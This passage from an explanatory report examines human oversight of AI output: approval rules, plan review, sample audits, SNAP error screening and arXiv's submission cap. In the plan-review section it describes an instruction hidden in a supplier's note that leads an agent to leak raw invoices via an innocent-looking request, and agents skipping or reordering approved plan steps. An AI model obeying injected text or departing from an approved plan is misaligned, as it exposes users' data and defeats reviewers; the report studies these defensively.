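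The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action. People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show this. People were also not assigned to the groups fully at random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

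If nearly everything goes into the "ask" tier, the organisation still has an approval queue. The opposite mistake is to put a dangerous item in a tier that nobody reviews. Yan also built an AI sorter, which would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. The company can look for such mistakes by sampling its routine replies and counting how many promise money.

### Reviewing plans and combined consequences

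Users reject Claude's plans far more often than its single requests, so a plan may get closer attention. A plan can also reveal harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, a request that looks harmless on its own.

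The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
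| The same facts, with their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be chance. People took twice as long with the best screen as with the simplest, and still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. Unsafe requests were far more common in the test than they would be at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends making it clearer what consequences an action has and whether anyone can reverse it.

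Agents don't always follow plans, so a good plan doesn't guarantee good actions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with several models and plans. Some models often skipped phases of the plan or did them in the wrong order, and compliance was lower on a harder set of problems. Reminding the agent of the plan every five steps helped. An organisation that reviews plans should also use software to block any step outside the approved plan, and should count how often that happens.

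People can also approve a bad plan because it sounds sensible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix imperfect plans but was mentally demanding, and plausible plans misled some into trusting an agent that was wrong. Plan review therefore suits long tasks with a few important choices better than thousands of short, unrelated replies.

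### Auditing random samples

An organisation can check a random sample thoroughly instead of reviewing every item briefly. This won't correct errors in the other items, but it shows how common errors are, and the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of items.

If a share *p* of items is wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. So if *n* random checks find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

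To show that fewer than 1 item in 1,000 is wrong, auditors need about 3,000 checks without an error. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. If they find one error, they need about 4,750 checks in total to support the same limit.

A system has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain no errors only 22% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, the figure is 74%. Bad systems fail quickly, though. The company's drafts are wrong 2% of the time, so a sample of 150 would contain at least one error 95% of the time.

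Fewer checks are needed when the stakes are lower. In the experiment with AI-written briefs, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong, and about 67 briefs without an error would have been enough to rule that out. Lijo found no natural errors in 140 briefs, which puts the error rate below 2.1% if the briefs can be treated as independent.

The rule assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 3,000 items shows only that the error rate is below 1 in 500. Auditors therefore need more time per item than ordinary reviewers, and the organisation should test them with seeded errors too. It also has to start the audit again when the supplier changes the model.

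An audit of flagged items does not measure how much the system missed. The insurer's 989,110 unflagged claims contain 100 frauds, about 1 in 9,900. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none, and the insurer could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 990 frauds a month, which is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 48%. To show a sensitivity of at least 80%, it would have to check about 13,000 claims and find no fraud, which would take 2,200 hours at 10 minutes each. It can avoid much of that work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed frauds are likely to be most common, and giving those claims less weight in the estimate.

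Sampling leaves most people without individual review. Knowing that mistakes are rare does little for someone who wrongly loses benefits, and in Europe the GDPR often requires meaningful human involvement in decisions that serious. These are good reasons to keep full review for high-stakes decisions. The insurer can pay unflagged claims without reviewing them and still investigate properly before it accuses anyone.

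For less serious decisions, an appeal to a person may be enough. But the Medicare Advantage figures show that people seldom appeal, so audits should also cover decisions that nobody appealed. People whose cases get 2.5 minutes each, or 1.2 seconds, already receive little individual review.

### Reviewing food-benefit payments

America's Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food, already relies on sampling. Each month, state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases and interview the households again. The results give each state's payment error rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more must themselves pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits, which could come to hundreds of millions of dollars.

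In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used the audit data to simulate ways of catching errors before states pay. A statistical model can rank cases by risk so that reviewers search the riskiest ones, or an AI system can read every file and flag specific discrepancies. In the combined approach, reviewers check the flags first and then search the riskiest cases that have none. The table covers the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) that start with payment error rates of 6% or above.

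| Approach | Assumed time per check | Jurisdictions that get below 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking only | 10 minutes | 25 |
| AI flags only | 5 minutes | 19 |
| Combined | 5 minutes for a flag, 10 for a search | 26 |

Where both approaches work, risk ranking alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined approach. AI flags alone often fall short because some errors, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, leave no trace in the file. Reviewers can find these only by searching cases without flags.

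The cost estimates depend on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has tested. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of flags are right and that reviewers fix 80% of the errors behind them. At five minutes per flag, each correction then takes 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8), or about eight minutes, and costs about $5 at $40 an hour. If only 20% of flags were right, a correction would take 31 minutes and cost $21. If 8.3% were right, as in the insurer's queue, it would cost about $50.

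The simulation varies many of its assumptions, and the combined approach stays cheaper in most places, but it never varies the share of flags that are right. It does test doubling the time per flag, which affects costs in much the same way as halving that share, and this reduces the cost advantage from about seven times to four. A state could measure the share of correct flags in a small pilot before buying anything.

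### Limiting what comes in

The research repository arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, has tried to reduce the number of submissions its volunteer moderators have to check. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit of two papers per submitter per month from 1 October, calling it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

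According to Gault (2026), a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks. arXiv had already tried narrower measures, including requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to tell whether the limit slowed growth.

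A limit per person can't hold down total submissions if more people submit. The limit also applies only to whoever submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. arXiv could judge the limit better by moderators' hours and the delay to an ordinary paper than by total submissions, because the limit may help even if submissions keep growing.

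Volume limits suit organisations that receive work from outsiders who can produce it easily, such as companies that invite reports of security flaws. The limits can hold back good work when a productive person has three good papers in a month. An insurer can't limit how many claims its customers file, but a company that uses AI to draft replies could let it draft only as many as its reviewers can check, and have staff write the rest.

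### Deciding not to deploy

Sometimes none of these changes is enough. Suppose each AI draft saves the company five minutes of writing, worth $3. At 10,000 drafts a week, that saves $30,000. If 200 of the drafts are wrong and nobody reviews them, the system pays for itself only if a wrong reply does less than $150 of harm on average. This assumes that replies written by staff are never wrong.

Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors raise that limit to about $885. Reviewers who catch 44% and reject a tenth of the good drafts lower it to $134, because their time and the needless rewrites cost more than the errors they prevent. With those reviewers, reviewing isn't the best choice at any level of harm. The company should send the drafts unread if the harm is below $150 and write the replies itself if the harm is above $150.

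But staff make mistakes too. If 1% of their replies were wrong, the same reviewers would be worth having when a wrong reply does between $170 and about $1,250 of harm. So a company needs to know its staff's error rate before it rejects an AI system, and it can measure that rate with the same kind of random audit.

The case for having people do the work instead of the AI is strongest when checking the output takes as long as doing the work, as with a summary of a long legal dispute, or when mistakes are irreversible and unlikely to be noticed. The US Energy Department made a similar choice in 2006, when it stopped polygraph screening for most of its staff. The decision to keep using people need not be permanent, since a later version of the system might pass the audit that the current one failed.
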